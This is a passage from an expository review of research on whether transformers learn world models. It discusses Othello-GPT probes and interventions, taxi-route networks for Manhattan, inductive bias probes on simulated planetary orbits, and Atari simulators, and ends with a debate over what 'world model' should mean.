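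In hindsight the new labels are natural, because the network predicts moves for both players and with "mine" and "yours" it needs to learn only one set of rules. Some of its attention heads attend only to one player's moves, which suggests that it separates the two sides in this way. The new labels also made interventions much simpler. Adding a single vector at each layer was enough to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", and left 0.10 errors per game, compared with 2.72 without an intervention. Another vector erased discs and left 0.02 errors per game.

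In both cases g was a weighted sum, and only φ, the description of the board, changed. With linear maps, the network meets the criteria for relative ownership but not for colour, so only relative ownership is explicit to a linear reader.

There may be no neutral way to choose the description. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a unit equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The unit could be a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law. A researcher who tries many descriptions is also more likely to find one that works by chance. The new labels for Othello are convincing because they are simple, they fit the rules, and they led to a successful intervention.

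With these labels, Othello-GPT meets some of the conditions more clearly than others. Ownership seems to be learned, because working out colours from moves takes several steps. Emptiness is not learned, because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its token has appeared, and a weighted sum of the input can detect that. The interventions show that the world model causally affects the network's output.

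It is harder to say whether the network's world model is emergent. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, argue that one can work out most of an Othello board from the list of legal moves. If so, a network trained to predict legal moves may track the board because it needs nearly all of the board to predict them. But their claim can't be right for the end of a game, because with four squares empty there are at most 2⁴ = 16 possible lists of legal moves and far more possible boards.

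Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello result to larger architectures in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and report up to 99% accuracy at linking the models' activations to the board without supervision. The models also learned similar features.

### A board built from many small rules

Even a causal representation may not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes got the whole board right with the first layer from which they could read all the legal moves. If the network always computed its moves from the board, the board should be readable at an earlier layer than the moves. But from about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes readable first, and this became more common towards the end. The same thing happened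 when the probes had to get only 90% of the board right, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler clues may be enough to predict legal moves. But changing the represented board changed the predictions in the second half of the game too, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to have more than one way to find legal moves.

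The board may also come from rules of thumb. Mitchell describes a 2024 investigation by a group of students, who found individual units that followed very specific rules. One rule was that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are "yours". This rule is right if the new disc trapped the discs along that row, but can be wrong if the disc trapped others along a different line. The students concluded that Othello-GPT probably combines many such rules, whose mistakes mostly cancel out, rather than using a short general procedure. They couldn't rule out that it had learned a short procedure as well.

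Mitchell compares such a collection of local rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, a complicated system of circles that predicted the planets' positions fairly well. She doubts that the rules could be adapted to a new situation, such as a board of 100 squares. But a transformer can't update the board one move at a time as a person would. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would require about as many layers as moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves. Applying many local rules in parallel may be close to the best that a network with so few layers can do.

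Li, Viégas and Wattenberg take the rules of thumb to show that the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour. Their criteria hardly restrict how the first layers compute the world model. A network that looked up the board in an enormous table of games would meet them if its later layers then worked out the legal moves from the board. Anyone who thinks that a world model has to be compact or general needs to add another condition.

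### Street maps from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) test the network's outputs instead of its activations. They consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a city where each step leads from one intersection to another. They say a network has recovered the world if the sequences it can generate are exactly those the rules allow.

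A common test is whether the network's next step is legal, but this can be far too easy. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A network that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different states may also allow the same next steps and differ only in which steps are legal much later.

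Vafa, Chen and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations, using two measures:

- Compression tests pairs of sequences that lead to the same state. The network should accept the same continuations after both, because how a taxi reached a corner makes no difference to where it can go next.
- Distinction tests pairs that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of the continuations that are possible from only one of the states which the network also accepts after only one of the sequences.

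They trained transformers on routes between the 4,580 intersections of their map of Manhattan. Each route listed a start, a destination and directions such as "north" and "east". One network learned from the shortest routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points. Another learned from the shortest routes after the streets' lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third learned from random walks. They also ran the tests on the two trained versions of Othello-GPT. The table shows how accurately the probe identified the taxi's current intersection or the state of a square. The last column shows the share of routes or games that stayed legal when 10% of the network's steps were replaced by random legal ones.

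| Training data | Sequences | Next step legal | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction, recall | Legal after detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 2.9 million | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 31 million | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0.11 million | 95% | 91% | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
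| Random Othello | 20 million | 99.99% | 98% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, but usually failed when it had to take a detour. The Othello-GPT trained on random games passed every test, which agrees with the results from the probes and interventions.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues generated 6,400 routes from each taxi network and tried to draw a street map that fitted them. Their method kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not be followed otherwise. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. As a control, they put random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's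 errors weren't just random.

A network can score badly on recall even if it has an accurate world model. A driver who knew every street in Manhattan but only ever suggested the shortest route would do badly, because most legal turns aren't on the shortest route. This may explain part of the low recall for the networks trained on shortest routes and for the one trained on experts' Othello moves. It doesn't explain the low compression scores as easily, because the best way to continue depends only on the current place and the destination.

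The compression test is also strict. It samples 30 continuations for each pair of sequences and counts a single disagreement as a failure. If a network had a 0.1% chance of disagreeing at each step, and each continuation had 50 steps, it would fail 78% of the time. The network trained on random walks scored 100% on compression with single-step continuations and 50% with complete ones.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues suggest that random data help a network recover the structure of its world. This is plausible, since random walks reach places that sensible routes miss. But the networks trained on random data also had the most data. The random Othello games outnumbered the championship games by nearly 180 to one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

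### Kepler's orbits and Newton's forces

A network might also have learned a world model that shows only when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this with what they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it retrains the network itself:

1. Invent a task whose answer depends only on the state of the world. For Othello, give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
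2. Train the network further on a small number of examples.
3. Record its predictions for new inputs, and repeat with many invented tasks.

If a network bases its predictions on the board alone, it should make the same prediction in each task for two games that reach the same board, and should often make different predictions for games that reach different boards. R-IB measures how well predictions agree for the same board, and D-IB measures how much they differ between boards. Both are scaled so that 1 is perfect.

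A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. One that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello did not improve the scores and may have lowered them. On a simpler task, in which an agent moves along a line of five positions, training on the original sequences raised the transformer's R-IB from 0.27 to 0.48 but lowered its D-IB from 0.74 to 0.68.

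The Othello networks seemed to group boards by their legal moves. When Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Networks that scored better on the two measures together also learned other tasks about the board more easily, such as predicting which player had more discs.

Their main example comes from the history of astronomy. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force:

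F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict forces, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, all nonsensical, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they instead trained a predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

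This comparison is somewhat unfair because the other predictor received the planet's mass directly, while the positions contain very little information about it. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its own mass. But a network that represented distance should still have predicted forces that fell off with the square of the distance, and three of the five laws did not include distance at all.

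In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how the network received its input. The network had a separate token for each of 7,000 ranges of each coordinate, and nothing in the input showed which ranges were close together. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from the trained token vectors with an R² of only 0.86, which makes distances hard to calculate. They then trained new transformers on a simpler problem, one planet orbiting a fixed sun. They gave these networks exact coordinates, with some noise added during training, and varied how many past positions each network could use.

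| Positions available | Linear probe for force, R² | Linear probe for the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the networks were given only two positions, which cover too little of the orbit to fit an ellipse well, the force became almost perfectly readable. With 100 positions, the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse became readable instead, and the predictions were more accurate. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

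The probes don't show that the networks use either quantity. The sun's mass was the same in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's current position, and a probe might estimate it well even from a layer that computed arbitrary non-linear functions of position. But the experiment does show that the earlier result is ambiguous, because a network that fits ellipses has a model of orbits, though not the one that Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested for. Failing an inductive bias probe is evidence against a particular world model, but the network may have another.

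### Why the tests disagree

The taxi networks show one way a network can pass a probe but fail a test of behaviour. Their probe read the current intersection, which is the state of the world, while the detours tested which streets lead where. A network can represent its location without representing how the streets connect. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criteria leave out these connections, so a network could meet them for location and still produce an impossible map.

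Averages can also hide the difference. A probe that finds the right intersection 91% of the time is wrong at nearly one step in ten, and a 50-step route gives many chances for a mistake to matter.

Another reason the two tests of Othello disagree is that compression and distinction measure what a trained network does in the game it has learned, while an inductive bias probe measures what it learns when trained on a new task. A network could represent the board accurately but still solve the new task with some other feature, such as the list of legal moves. The two papers also tested different transformers, because Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained their own networks.

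Conversely, a linear probe for black and white discs failed on the version of Othello-GPT that passed nearly every test of behaviour, because the probe used the wrong description of the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it doesn't depend on such descriptions. It checks only whether two games lead to the same state, and the result is the same whether the discs are described as "black" and "white" or as "mine" and "yours", as long as the description of the state includes whose turn it is.

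A more extreme case is a program that plays noughts and crosses from a table with a reply for every possible sequence of moves. It would pass any test of its moves, but no part of it would keep track of the board.

### Keeping what the task needs

A network may not need a full world model. Li, Cao and Cheung borrow a theory from reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) that describes several ways to simplify the state of a world. The most detailed keeps everything needed to predict what will happen after any action. A coarser one keeps only the value of each action, and the coarsest keeps only the best action.

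In one task, a language model reads where some objects are and where they should be, then instructs an agent that can move left or right, pick things up and put them down. Suppose the agent is at a basket containing a beer that belongs in a crate one step to the right. To choose the next action, the model only needs to know that the beer is here and has to go somewhere else. It would also have to track a coat, a key and everything else in the room if it had to answer any possible question about the future.

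Researchers probed the activations from which models including Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 chose their next action. Models that did reasonably well, through either fine-tuning on the task or better pretraining, tended to preserve the information needed to reach the goal rather than the whole state and how it changes. Models that performed close to chance did not preserve the state well at any level of detail.

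Li, Cao and Cheung say that the models discard details the task doesn't require. Since a transformer's activations almost always identify its whole prompt, those details probably remain but become harder to read. The finding helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Othello-GPT needs most of the board to find legal moves, so probes find the board. A model that answers questions about one object doesn't need a full inventory, so a probe for the inventory may fail.

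One would therefore expect networks trained to simulate a world to have the most complete models of it. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) studied two such networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, which learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong so that other programs could practise in the simulation. IRIS is a transformer, and DIAMOND produces images by gradually removing noise. In both, linear probes could read object positions and the score, and non-linear probes did only slightly better. Moving the activations along the probes' directions changed the simulated game correspondingly.

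These simulators are trained to predict the effects of actions, which Othello-GPT was not separately trained to do. But by the other criteria, the positions of objects are a weak test. In Pong, the ball is a bright patch on a dark screen and the paddles move only up and down, so multiplying each pixel's brightness by its column number and adding up the results gives the ball's horizontal position, apart from a constant, as long as the score doesn't change. A weighted sum of either the input or the output, which is also a picture of the game, could do much of what the probe did. A better test would be to probe for something that no single frame shows and that the next frame doesn't directly reveal, such as which way the ball will bounce several steps later.

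### A structure or a competence?

Part of the dispute is about what "world model" should mean. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use the term only for an internal structure. They argue that perfect performance isn't enough, because a program could play noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up each move in a table, and it seems unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. They think people who argue about world models usually want to know how a system works, and two systems with the same outputs can work very differently.

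Vafa, Chen and colleagues say that a network recovers a world if it generates all and only the sequences possible there. By this definition, the table has a perfect world model. Their approach is practical because it works on systems whose activations are secret and doesn't require anyone to guess how a network might represent its world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues add that large networks are hard to understand internally, and that even a correct account of a network's workings may not predict its behavior on new data. A taxi company that wants reliable directions, for example, has little reason to care whether a probe can find the current intersection in the network's activations.

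The two sides agree more than the term "world model" suggests. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg write that the crucial question is often whether good performance will carry over to situations unlike the test. Researchers use detours and new tasks to test this directly. Internal evidence is also useful because nobody can test every situation. A network that works out its moves from a representation of the board is more likely to succeed on boards it has never seen, as Othello-GPT did when researchers gave it boards that cannot arise in legal play.

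Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. In 2024, Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about the seating order of three people. It solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 on compression. These results don't show whether GPT-4 had no representation of the seating, had one that it used unreliably, or had several that conflicted. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out.

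Mitchell suggests asking which questions a world model should be able to answer, how easily the network can get the answers, and how far it can adapt to new situations. By these criteria, the results for Othello-GPT are mixed. The owner of each square can be decoded from its activations, and its later layers use this information, even for boards that cannot arise in legal play. But nothing in these experiments suggests that it could play on a larger board.
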